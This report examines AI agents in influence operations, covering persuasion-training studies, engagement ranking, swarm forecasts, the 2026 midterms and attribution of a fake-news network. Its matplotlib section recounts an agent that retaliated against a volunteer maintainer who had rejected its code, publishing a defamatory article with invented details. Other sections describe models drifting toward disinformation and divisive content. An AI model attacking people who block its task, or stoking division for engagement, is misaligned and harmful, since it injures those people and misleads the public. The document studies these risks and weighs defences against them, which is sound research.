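Evaluators need to measure the choice of grievance differently, and they can do most of this without human targets. They could score the divisions the model chooses before it posts anything, comparing them with survey data and with the choices of people who know the country. Testing the model on an invented society, described only in documents, would show whether it can work out what divides a population or is just recalling famous disputes. Adding a calendar of elections, court rulings and price rises would test timing, which the published criteria barely cover. Evaluators could report the selection decisions separately from the running of the accounts, and record each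 time a person intervened. They would have reason to publish the scores but not the chosen grievances, since a list of a real country's most exploitable divisions would help people who want to exploit them.

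## Divisive messages that nobody asked for

In Anthropic's division scenario, a person asks for conflict, whereas the shop in the earlier example asked its agent only for attention. Suppose the agent publishes 100 posts on each of three topics on the shop's social media page. The first topic gets 2 responses, the second 3 and the third 9, so the agent then posts only about the third.

At these rates, another 300 posts spread evenly over the three topics would bring about 14 responses, and 300 posts on the third topic alone would bring about 27. But the evidence for the switch is weak. If the second and third topics were equally popular, a gap of 9 to 3 or wider would occur by chance about 13 percent of the time. An agent that drops the other topics will never discover such a mistake, because it stops collecting data on them.

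Suppose the first two topics are shoes and delivery times, and the third is immigration. The agent chose immigration in the sense that it compared alternatives and would have picked shoes if shoes had drawn the 9 responses. It did not choose immigration for being divisive, because it used only the response counts and would have picked an uncontroversial third topic with the same counts. The people who responded also influenced the choice, as did whoever put immigration on the list. If the model drew up the list itself, the shopkeeper may not have known that politics was a possibility.

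The operator's knowledge also changes over time. On the first day, the shopkeeper knows only the goal. A week later, the shopkeeper learns from a report that engagement has roughly doubled, but not how the agent achieved this. Once the shopkeeper has read the posts, leaving the agent running is also a decision, whether or not the law would treat it as intent to cause the result.

All this assumes that divisive material really does get more responses. Researchers have tested that with artificial audiences and with human ones.

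### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign speeches for American congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Their instructions were to stay true to the product description, biography or article.

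For each item, the model wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both and picked one. (The paper's two sample personas are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.) The researchers then trained the model further on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the training, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. For each item, it minimises this quantity:

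$$L = -\log \pi(m_{\text{win}} \mid a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

Here *π* is the probability the model gives a text, *a* is the product, candidate or news story, and *m*<sub>win</sub> is the winning message together with the reasoning that led to it. The two competing messages are *m*₁ and *m*₂, *t<sub>i</sub>* is the comment from audience member *i*, and *λ*, set to 1, weights the comments. The simpler method uses only the first term. Neither term refers to truth or hostility, so if a false or hostile message wins, the model learns from it as it would from any other winner.

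El and Zou tested the models on new items and had GPT-4o check the messages for several kinds of harm. The results below are the shares of harmful messages before and after training with text feedback.

| Task | Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Contests won against the untrained model | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Sales | Pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
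| Elections | Contests won against the untrained model | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Elections | Speeches with populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Elections | Speeches with figures not in the biography | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Contests won against the untrained model | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Social media | Posts with figures not in the article | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
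| Social media | Posts that encourage unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten harm measures rose after training. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which contained fewer invented figures. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The paper's most striking number, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. "Disinformation" here means any figure that was not in the source, such as a bombing death toll of 80 when the article said at least 78.

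The paper's summary also lists a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but these results don't belong together. The gain comes from Llama trained with text feedback, while the increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric come from Qwen trained by the simpler method, which raised Qwen's vote share by only 2.4 percentage points.

The rise in populist language is the most important result for influence campaigns, and also the most robust. When El and Zou replaced the biographies of their simulated voters with only basic facts such as age, education and income, populist language still rose 14 to 25 percent above its starting level for both models and both training methods. On average, invented figures became neither more nor less common in speeches to this audience.

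The check for populism looked for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". In one example, the untrained model presented a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, the model wrote a speech against "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Both training methods produced that phrase, so it may well come from the candidate's biography. If so, the model learned to give more prominence to an enemy the biography already mentioned.

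The researchers also chose the model's subject, since every speech was about a particular candidate. The model learned that naming an opponent helps, which could make an existing wedge issue worse, but the experiment doesn't show that a model would seek out wedge issues on its own.

El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on human readers. In 925 choices by 38 people, the trained Llama's pitch won 56.2% of the time, close to its result with the simulated customers. They calculated the statistical significance as if all 925 choices were independent, but each person made about 25 of them, so the result is somewhat less certain than it looks. The test also doesn't show whether real voters would prefer the more populist speeches. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know the facts and punish a model for making things up.

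### Human users and Twitter's ranking

An experiment on Twitter provides more useful evidence from human users on political posts. The platform's default feed ranked posts by how likely a user was to react to them. In April 2023 it predicted ten kinds of reaction, including reposting, replying and staying on a post for at least two minutes. An algorithm that ranks posts this way can promote hostile ones without anyone programming it to, if users react to them more.

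In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this feed with a chronological one. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that user followed. The participants then rated all the tweets, with the two sets mixed together in random order.

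The researchers measured the differences in standard deviations of the ratings in the chronological feed. Tweets picked by the algorithm expressed more anger, by 0.47, and among political tweets the difference was 0.75. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24. After reading them, people felt worse about those opponents, by 0.17.

Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06, but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm's feed. A company that looked only at time and reactions would have seen a success. It would have had to ask its users to learn that they didn't value the political tweets, and the shopkeeper likewise can't tell from the weekly engagement report whether people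 value the messages.

However, people seemed to want some of the hostility the algorithm showed them. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what each person said they wanted to see, attacks on that person's own side became less common, but attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level.

The study captured each feed at a single moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The effects it found on feelings may not last. Experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps. But the finding about which posts the algorithm selected doesn't depend on whether the effects last. It shows that a system whose only target is engagement can favour hostile material in real users' feeds.

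Twitter's algorithm could only choose among posts people had written. An agent can also write more of whatever works, so the same incentive could affect what it writes as well as what it promotes.

### Other pressures, and some evidence against

A language model may favour divisive material before it receives any feedback. *Polarization by Default* (2026) audited how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google selected posts for social media users under six styles of instruction. The models tended to prefer more polarised posts. A neutral instruction produced the second-strongest preference of the six, so an agent given no guidance on tone won't necessarily make neutral choices.

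Feedback can also push agents away from divisive messages. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) analysed a network of AI accounts known as Chirpers. Among the accounts that posted toxic material, 80% got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20% got far more when they were toxic. If each account had run the three-topic calculation on its own results, the 80% would have moved towards non-toxic posts and the rest towards toxic ones.

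The audience therefore matters a great deal. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that posts about philosophy and identity drew more engagement than technical ones on Moltbook, another social network for agents. An agent trying to please that audience might talk about what it means to be an AI. This is usually a harmless subject, but in February 2026, an agent that had spent some time on Moltbook turned that subject into a grievance.

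### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer. It offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. By the agent's own measurement, the change made one operation take 36% less time.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the request. The project required a human who could show they understood any new code, because poor contributions from coding agents were overwhelming its volunteers. Willison (2026) noted the next day that the task was also labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh had prepared it for beginners to practise on.

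Shambaugh (2026) describes what followed in a series of posts, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. On 11 February, the agent published an article of about 1,100 words accusing him by name of prejudice against AI contributors. The agent speculated about his insecurities, presented invented details as facts, and described the rejection in the language of oppression and justice. It then linked to the article from the closed request.

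A second article on the agent's blog, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists its steps. The agent searched Shambaugh's record and found at least seven similar improvements of his that the project had accepted. It then accused him of hypocrisy, citing one that gave a smaller speed-up than the agent's own. It recorded "Research is weaponizable" as one of its lessons. Its plans included monitoring his response, possibly appealing to the other maintainers, and documenting future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

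That last step turns a dispute over one code change into a cause. If no person directed the agent, it picked the grievance, the target and the timing itself, which is more than Anthropic reports Claude doing in any of the operations it caught. The mechanism differed from the three-topic calculation. The agent had no engagement figures that favoured attacking Shambaugh, but he had stopped it from completing its task.

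### What the operator had instructed

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". In the statement, which Shambaugh published in part, the operator said they had told the agent to act as an autonomous scientific coder that would find and fix bugs in open-source projects and submit the results. The agent also had instructions to blog frequently about its work so that the operator could follow it without getting messages.

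In the statement, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared. One line reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it comes between two denials and is probably a slip for "did not". The operator's other instructions were short. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, the operator told the agent to "act more professional". The agent also published an apology, but the operator left the agent running for days.

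OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file that both the operator and the agent can edit. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions and support free speech. Other instructions included "Don't stand down", but also "Don't be an asshole". The file contained no instruction to attack people who rejected the agent's code. The operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared, so the agent may have written some of them itself.

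Most of this comes from an anonymous person with a reason to play down their own part. The independent evidence is the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site where the project's developers share code. Shambaugh found that the agent had been active day and night for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours in. A person probably wasn't typing everything, but the operator could have sent a message at any point. The agent later commented that it received corrective guidance only after the incident, but this is weak evidence because the same comment gave a confused account of who had deployed it.

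Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. These are one well-informed person's estimates. The agent's full logs and the editing history of its personality file could settle much of the question, but the operator has not published them.

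Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* was more sceptical before the operator came forward. The agent's blog had a template for posts about daily insights, and Gizmodo took this as a sign that someone had set the agent up to produce dramatic articles, which would make a careless person responsible. The operator's statement partly supports this, since the agent did have orders to blog often about its work, but those orders are different from an order to attack a named volunteer.

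*No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on gaps in accountability for AI, uses the case as an example and argues that events moved too fast for any human oversight to intervene. That is true only of oversight that starts after the agent has begun to act. A rule requiring approval before publication would have held the article back however quickly the agent wrote it, but the operator had chosen to let the agent respond without asking.

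### From one dispute to a political campaign

Shambaugh called the attack an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper", meaning someone who controls what enters widely used software. The attack only partly fits the usual definition of an influence operation. The agent tried to change what the public believed about Shambaugh, and nobody could tell who was behind it. But it argued openly as an AI, under one name, and did not pretend to be many people. If the operator's account is true, no person organised the effort.

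About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw about the attack sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the original discussion. He was the target and didn't count systematically, and some commenters may already have disliked the project's policy. Still, the pattern suggests that an agent's one-sided version of a dispute can persuade people who see only that version.

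The case is limited evidence about political campaigns. The agent built a grievance around its own rejection, which is much easier than studying a country's population to find out which dispute would divide it. It didn't run a network of fake accounts, adapt its message over weeks or pick a politically useful date, and Shambaugh reported no further attacks. The case also became known because it was unusual. People had installed software of this kind on hundreds of thousands of computers, and nobody knows how many agents accepted a rejection quietly or how many attacked someone who never found out.

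MJ Rathbun's behaviour would be more relevant to politics if the obstacle were political. A property company might tell an agent to win planning permission for a housing development, and a residents' group might object. An agent that behaved like MJ Rathbun could research the group's leaders, accuse them of prejudice against newcomers and publish this before the council votes. The town would then have a public fight over who was welcome there, even though the company had asked only for planning permission.

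The matplotlib case makes the housing scenario more plausible because the set-up was ordinary. The operator had given the agent a legitimate job, a blog and permission to respond, and the personality file contained no elaborate attempt to defeat a model's safety training. But the housing scenario also requires an agent to treat a whole group as an obstacle and recognise that an accusation of prejudice would be useful locally. A single attack on a programmer can't show how often that would happen.

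## Forecasts of autonomous swarms and the record by December 2026

MJ Rathbun was a single agent that attacked one person, Shambaugh. Three weeks earlier, on 22 January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues published a forecast in *Science* of what thousands of agents could do together. The 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists, the journalist Maria Ressa and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang.

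They call such a group a malicious AI swarm and define it by five abilities. Its agents keep the same identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, and adapt as people and platforms respond. They can also work with very little human oversight and on several platforms. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst compare older networks of automated accounts to a megaphone and a swarm to a "coordinated social organism".

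Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to map who is connected to whom, identify communities and their beliefs, and track trending topics. That would give the agents much of the choice of audience and some of the choice of issue. They also expect swarms to test huge numbers of small variations in their messages and spread the ones that do best, much as the shop's agent did with its three topics. Whoever runs the swarm would still set the goal, at least at first. But they raise the possibility that large groups of agents could develop their own norms and abandon the operator's constraints, citing a 2025 paper co-written by Andrea Baronchelli, one of Schroeder's co-authors.

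A draft that Schroeder and colleagues released in June 2025 was more explicit about who would make the decisions. "In the near term, human operators will still steer agent swarms," they wrote, with the agents making limited adjustments. They expected that the balance would probably shift later towards swarms that optimise themselves. The *Science* version omits the first prediction and states the second more cautiously.

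### Why false agreement might matter more than a good post

*AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, a statement from the Max Planck Society, where Cha works, calls "synthetic consensus" the main danger. This is the illusion that many independent people hold the same view. People often treat agreement among others as evidence, which is reasonable when those others have judged independently. If 25 people judge independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, their majority will be right about 85 percent of the time. If one operator controls all 25 accounts, their agreement is no stronger evidence than that operator's word alone.

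A swarm could plant the same opinion in communities that have little contact with one another. It could write in each community's own vocabulary and like its own posts to make them look popular. People on both sides of a political divide might then believe that the other side had come to agree with them. Schroeder and colleagues also describe the reverse tactic, closer to pressing a wedge issue, in which agents feed each group a different version of events to keep the groups apart.

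Neither method requires an agent to choose the issue. A person could pick the claim and leave the agents to make it look popular, so this part of the forecast could come true even if people made all the important selection decisions.

The argument has five steps, and the evidence for them was uneven when the article appeared.

| Step | Evidence in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Language models can write falsehoods that pass as human and can change people's minds | Experiments with people supported both |
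| Many agents can keep identities, coordinate and adapt with little supervision | Laboratory systems, and partial examples in real operations |
| Such agents can avoid detectors that look for suspiciously similar accounts | Mainly reasoning about how older detectors work |
| People follow what their peers seem to think more than they follow evidence | The article's main text cites nothing for this |
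| A swarm can therefore create a false consensus that changes opinions and harms democracy | No observed case |

For the second step, the best example from a real operation was the influence-for-hire network that Anthropic reported in April 2025, with its hundred persistent personas. On a Lawfare podcast, researchers also discussed documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, that describe a product called the "Smart Propaganda System". According to the documents, it collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. Such profiling could help choose audiences, but a product description doesn't show how much the software decides.

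The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, that people give more weight to their peers' opinions than to evidence. This is a much stronger claim than the plausible one that people care what their peers think, and it has to hold for strangers on social media as well as for friends.

The Internet Research Agency's Twitter posts had no detectable effect, which also complicates the argument. If the reason was slow, costly human labour, AI could remove that limit. But if the reason was that posts from strangers rarely change anyone's mind, cheaper labour would only produce more ineffective posts. The study of the agency can't distinguish between these explanations.

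The paper presents the harms as "conditional claims". It predicts them mainly where platforms reward coordinated messages and do little to establish where they came from. It also lists developments that could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets.

### Remedies

Schroeder and colleagues don't expect any defence to stop swarms completely. They want to make operations more expensive and easier to discover.

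They first propose that platforms search continuously for accounts whose coordination is statistically unlikely, with public audits of the detectors. This avoids having to rule on which posts are true. Because defenders can't see how a swarm makes its decisions, the authors also want researchers to test the detectors against simulated swarms. The simulations that researchers built later in 2026 might be usable for this. The authors also propose "AI shields" that users could install to label or hide suspicious posts.

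Other proposals would have platforms let people prove that they are human while posting anonymously. Platforms could also stop paying for content that swarms spread, discount artificial engagement when ranking posts, and publish audited figures on automated traffic. AI developers would run standard persuasion tests on their models. An "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies, would verify incidents and share the evidence. The June 2025 draft had proposed United Nations backing for the observatory.

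The paper lists several weaknesses in these measures. Real grassroots movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, and a swarm could learn to imitate them. It could also send false reports to the AI shields so that they hide its opponents. Many people have no identity documents, and dissidents may need to hide theirs. Politicians, who are often among the main sources of manipulation, would have to pass some of these measures.

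Most of these remedies would work the same way whether a person or an agent had picked the issue, which is useful because defenders seldom know which did. The persuasion tests could miss a model that is mediocre at persuading people but good at finding the dispute that divides them.

### Fewer posts on X

The best public data on whether operators have moved toward autonomous swarms comes from Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*. The company trained machine-learning models to find inauthentic pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X, and compared the accounts' activity in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

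Although text had become easier to generate, the accounts' post volume fell by half over the period, and their original posts did not get longer. The number of active accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. From this, Two Six concluded that operators were not widely using agents to create accounts, either because they lacked the skill or because X's defences were good enough. The operators reused old accounts for new campaigns instead. Two Six's conclusion covers only the creation of accounts, so an operator could still buy or reuse an account and hand it to an agent, as IntelEye did with the 10,000 it bought.

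Other changes fit the forecast better. The accounts posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russia ones stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as a person who sleeps would. Schroeder and colleagues had predicted more human-like posting rhythms, although a simple timer can also produce such pauses. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russia accounts and doubled among pro-China ones. The median pro-Russia account used six languages, up from two.

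Very few people responded. The typical account got one like, share or other engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year, about 15 pro-Russia accounts were exceptions, with tens of thousands of followers and an average of 17 to 22 engagements per post, at least fifty times the typical rate. Some of those engagements came from other inauthentic accounts.

Two Six also found that pro-Russia accounts made 264 percent more personal attacks on Donald Trump and other Americans than in 2024, while positive messages about the United States or any American fell by 82 percent between 2025 and 2026. The company attributes the change to Moscow's disappointment that Trump had not forced Ukraine into a peace favourable to Russia. If so, the accounts were following Russian policy, which would explain the change without software having picked a more promising grievance.

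But these data are a poor test for swarms. The method only covers accounts on X that last for some time and at least occasionally post openly pro-Russia, anti-Ukraine or pro-China material. It excludes accounts that pose as locals and discuss only local politics, which is what a well-run swarm would probably do. It also excludes Iran. Part of the apparent fall in volume could come from accounts becoming humanlike enough to escape the models. Two Six reports that its models found 83 percent of the inauthentic accounts on average, but a company can only measure this against accounts it already knows about.

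On its other accuracy measure, an average of 86 percent of the accounts the models flagged were correctly identified. At that rate, a platform that removed 10,000 flagged accounts would wrongly remove about 1,400, so the first of the *Science* remedies would be hard to apply.

### Producing content and changing minds

DiResta, writing in October 2026, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it unsettled whether the campaigns influence public opinion. In her opening examples, which concern production, Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft campaign doctrine and plan the Supreme Leader's funeral, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce articles.

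The distinction weakens some of the evidence that people cite for the forecast. Counts of accounts, posts and languages measure production. Experiments in which a chatbot changes someone's mind measure persuasion, but only in conversation. David Rand, one of the 22 authors, discussed such research in *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), including evidence that conversations with AI can shift voters' preferences between candidates. A false consensus can work without anyone in the audience having a conversation.

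An operation can also change what people talk about without changing what they think. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researchers in Jackson and Hendrix's interview, measured this for Storm-1516, a Russian campaign. They followed 11 invented stories about extravagant purchases by the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. In one, she had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together before, so the researchers could compare the number of posts containing both names with the total number about him.

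On average, the story made up about 8 percent of the conversation about Zelenskyy on X in the week after its release. That is a large share for a false story, although the figure would include posts mocking it. Storm-1516 reached that share with a few stories and paid influencers, during a period that began in 2023. The result supports the idea that apparent popularity is worth buying, but also shows that an operator can get it without a swarm.

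### The November 2026 midterms

The midterm elections on 3 November were the forecast's first national test in the United States. For comparison, a classified review found that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns in 2024 but found no evidence that any had successfully interfered, according to *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026).

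The public record for 2026 relies heavily on statements about classified material. In October, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, described a new assessment. They said that Russia was trying to harm the Democrats and weaken confidence in the vote, and that China, Iran and North Korea were also running influence efforts (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). No country appeared to be trying to hack voting systems. Both men belong to the party they described as the target, and outsiders can't read the assessment.

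They suggested that Russia was using American support for Ukraine as a wedge issue, as it had in the 2022 midterms. Because Russian operators were already using the issue then, an agent did not have to discover it in 2026.

Drozdiak, citing people familiar with US intelligence, reported a similar division of targets. Russian operators tried to discredit individual lawmakers who had supported Ukraine, Chinese operators focused on races that mattered for policy towards China, and Iranian operators attacked the electoral system as a whole. Officials and researchers worried that the operators would use AI to plan their midterm campaigns, as they had elsewhere, but it wasn't clear that they were.

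The false video about James Talarico was the best-documented case. Brandt reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Midterms* that more than 850,000 people saw it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika and other researchers connected the video to Storm-1516. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) notes that governments have publicly attributed Storm-1516 to Russian military intelligence.

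Storm-1516 had made a very similar accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota and then the Democratic candidate for vice president. The operators therefore reused the method against Talarico, who was in a close race that could decide control of the Senate. AI probably generated the video, but nothing published suggests that it chose the candidate, the accusation or the date.

Nearly a day after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim to users who asked about it, according to tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. AI Overview cited sources that didn't mention the matter. Brandt thinks the operators may have benefited from these answers by accident. No reliable article about the claim existed yet, so the chatbots had little else to draw on. The Breakout Scale has no category for a falsehood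 that reaches people through chatbots.

The *Science* paper had predicted a related tactic, in which operators would flood the web with text so that future models would learn from it. Retraining a model usually takes far longer than a day, so the Talarico claim almost certainly reached the chatbots through live web searches. There is also evidence of deliberate attempts to influence chatbots. Drozdiak points to a July study by the research group CASM Technology, in which chatbots cited falsehoods from a Russian propaganda group as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries.

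Another Russian campaign, Matryoshka, faked attacks on the Democrats by film and television actors, including Julia Roberts and Christopher Lloyd, according to a NewsGuard analysis reported by Bentivoglio (2026) in *La Russia usa i deepfake delle star contro i Democratici*. AI's role was again to imitate a face or voice.

None of the published midterm cases shows an agent choosing the issue, audience or timing. The Iran-linked network of fake Americans comes closest, because US officials said agents ran it almost entirely, but they didn't say that the agents chose immigration as its issue.

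The absence of a case is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2024. The Trump administration had dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the intelligence community's Foreign Malign Influence Center, arguing that they curtailed free speech. Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quotes a CNN report that the channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016. According to the same report, intelligence officials were tracking "familiar efforts" by Russia, China and Iran, which suggests that they had not seen a dramatic change in method. But an unfamiliar effort would have been easier to miss, because fewer people were looking and they had fewer ways to publish what they found.

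### Agents for American operations

Some Americans, including Erol Yayboke, want their government to use agents in this way. In the CSIS commentary about the emperor Augustus, he argues that the United States has concentrated on defence and on writing better messages, although "to whom and when" matter as much as the message.

In Yayboke's proposal, agents first find the websites and accounts that matter in a foreign country, and people check the list. Other agents then collect material from the approved sources, sort and analyse it, and report unusual changes to military operators and commanders. The agents can also write messages and suggest when and where to release them. Yayboke wants human control at several points, a ban on domestic use, and a rule that no content may encourage or excuse harm to civilians.

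This is one of the few public proposals to delegate selection decisions. A person would set the goal and make the final choice from options an agent had prepared. Checking that a source is reliable doesn't reveal whether the agent overlooked a better audience or a less harmful moment, and a busy commander will rarely ask for missing options.

*Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) describes a list of technology that US Special Operations Command hoped to buy within five to seven years, including agents to "increase the scale of influence operations". The list justifies this by saying that the online world moves too fast for military personnel to keep up. When Biddle asked about it, a spokesman answered that Pentagon policy requires human oversight and decision-making. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if people are too slow to run the campaign, they will also be too slow to review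 each decision in it. They would have to approve general rules and let the agents work within them.

The effects would also be hard to contain. American law and Pentagon policy generally prohibit military propaganda aimed at Americans, but, as Biddle points out, posts easily cross borders. An agent rewarded for engagement would have no reason to avoid American readers unless someone had built it to recognise them.

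Schroeder and colleagues argue that well-meaning swarms can't simply fight malicious ones, because the tactics that make swarms effective are deception, impersonation and emotional exploitation, which a responsible government shouldn't use. They would allow defensive agents only with independent oversight and clear labels on everything the agents post, and they still call state tools for intervening in speech "inherently political and risky". Yayboke doesn't ask for labels. He writes that the United States "does not have to play fair against foreign targets", but he also calls for ethical conduct and says the country can win without sinking to its rivals' level.

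His main argument is still serious, since rival states already use these tools and will not stop just because the United States abstains. But it assumes that such operations work, a question DiResta leaves open. Yayboke is also chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, so he may have a commercial interest in the answer.

### How the forecast stood in December 2026

Operators have built several of the abilities that Schroeder and colleagues described. According to US officials, the agent networks reported in September 2026 crudely combined three of them: coordination, little human oversight and work on several platforms. Accounts on X have become more human-like, commercial firms sell these services, and chatbots have repeated planted falsehoods. Agents have also kept identities over time, as seen in the persona records of the 2025 network and the memory files of the Iranian exiles.

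The accounts that Two Six followed have not produced more text, although cheaper text was expected to increase output. Adoption of agents has also been slower than the most urgent passages of the forecast might suggest. But the forecast covered "the next few years", so eleven months without a large, competent swarm doesn't refute it.

The central claim remains untested. Nobody has shown that a swarm made a real public believe in a false consensus, or that such a belief changed opinions or votes. To test this, researchers would need to know which accounts were artificial, who saw them, and what those people believed the public thought before and after seeing them. Platforms hold the first two kinds of data and would have to share them, as the article recommends.

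There is also no public case of a swarm that chose its own issue and then changed it in response to results. Whenever investigators could establish who picked the issue, it was a person. The June 2025 draft predicted this for the near term, in the sentence that the *Science* version omits.

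## Attribution: tracing a network that argued every side

Investigators can often find out who ran an influence operation without learning who paid for it or who picked its issues. For example, Anthropic traced a network of about seventy fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, but could not confirm who any of the agency's customers were. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and the network spread these articles through the sites' X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts.

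### What the sites published

The sites posed as independent local newsrooms and published articles under the names of journalists who did not exist. Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from legitimate reporting. The main audiences were in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

The network had no consistent politics. Its software had Claude rewrite a single story with opposite political slants for different audiences. It also added political angles to stories that had none, and moved stories into unrelated countries without their original context.

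Anthropic writes that the agency changed sides depending on "whoever was paying at the time". This claim goes further than the published evidence, because Anthropic also says it could not confirm which customers had commissioned the articles. An agency with customers on several sides would produce opposite versions of a story, but so might one still building up its sites in the hope of selling access to them. Anthropic found that the articles were designed to raise the sites' search engine rankings, which would make the sites more valuable to customers whatever their politics.

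### From seventy sites to one account

One link between the sites was their domain names, which were registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. Most of the commenting accounts were created in June and July of that year. These dates are weak evidence by themselves, since many unrelated sites open in any ten-week period.

The hosting is stronger evidence because all the sites ran from a single deployment, meaning one installation of software under one account. Unrelated sites often rent space from the same hosting company, but they have no reason to share an installation, and whoever controls the installation can change every site on it. Anthropic shared the deployment's identifier so that other companies could act on the connection.

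On 11 September 2025, the sites also published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Each version had a tone adjusted to its region, and numerous X accounts distributed the links at the same time. Real newspapers also publish similar articles at about the same time when they print the same news agency's story, but the regional changes in tone and the simultaneous posts on X are hard to explain without common control.

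Anthropic has not publicly explained how it linked the account to the company. As the model's provider, it could see the account's prompts and presumably knew who had registered and paid for it. *L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence*, a report by the French international broadcaster RFI, repeats the attribution to LKM and notes that the clients remain unidentified. Outsiders can therefore check more easily that the sites belong together than that LKM ran them.

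Timing can also lead to a sponsor if it matches something outside the network. Domino Theory's *France identifies network of fake news sites managed by Chinese state media* describes 13 sites that a French government agency linked to CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. Researchers at Graphika had earlier found that the sites' posting schedule matched CGTN's to the minute. The burst on 11 September matched only other activity in the network, so it could help identify an operator but not a customer.

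### Four questions with separate answers

A full attribution would establish which model an operation used, who ran the operation, who sponsored it and who chose its issues. The public evidence on the French network varies greatly across these questions.

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the articles? | Claude | Anthropic's own records |
| Who was the operator? | LKM Company, according to Anthropic | The shared deployment, dates, timing and probably account records |
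| Who was the sponsor? | Unknown, but possibly customers with a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda | The articles about Congo and the accounts that followed the network |
| Who chose the issues? | Unknown, but probably people at the agency or its customers | The standardised prompts, and Anthropic's description of what the operators wanted |

Investigators can learn little about an operator from the model its agents use. Anyone in a country that Anthropic serves can subscribe to Claude. Operators in Iran, China and Israel all built agents on Chinese open-weight models, so a Chinese model is poor evidence of a Chinese operation.

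Identifying the operator may also reveal little about the sponsor. The European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), found a network of fake X accounts that boosted posts from both Operation Overload, a campaign aligned with Russia, and Spamouflage, one aligned with China. It concluded that different customers could hire the same accounts. An analyst who had seen the network boost only one of these campaigns might have blamed one country for all of its activity.

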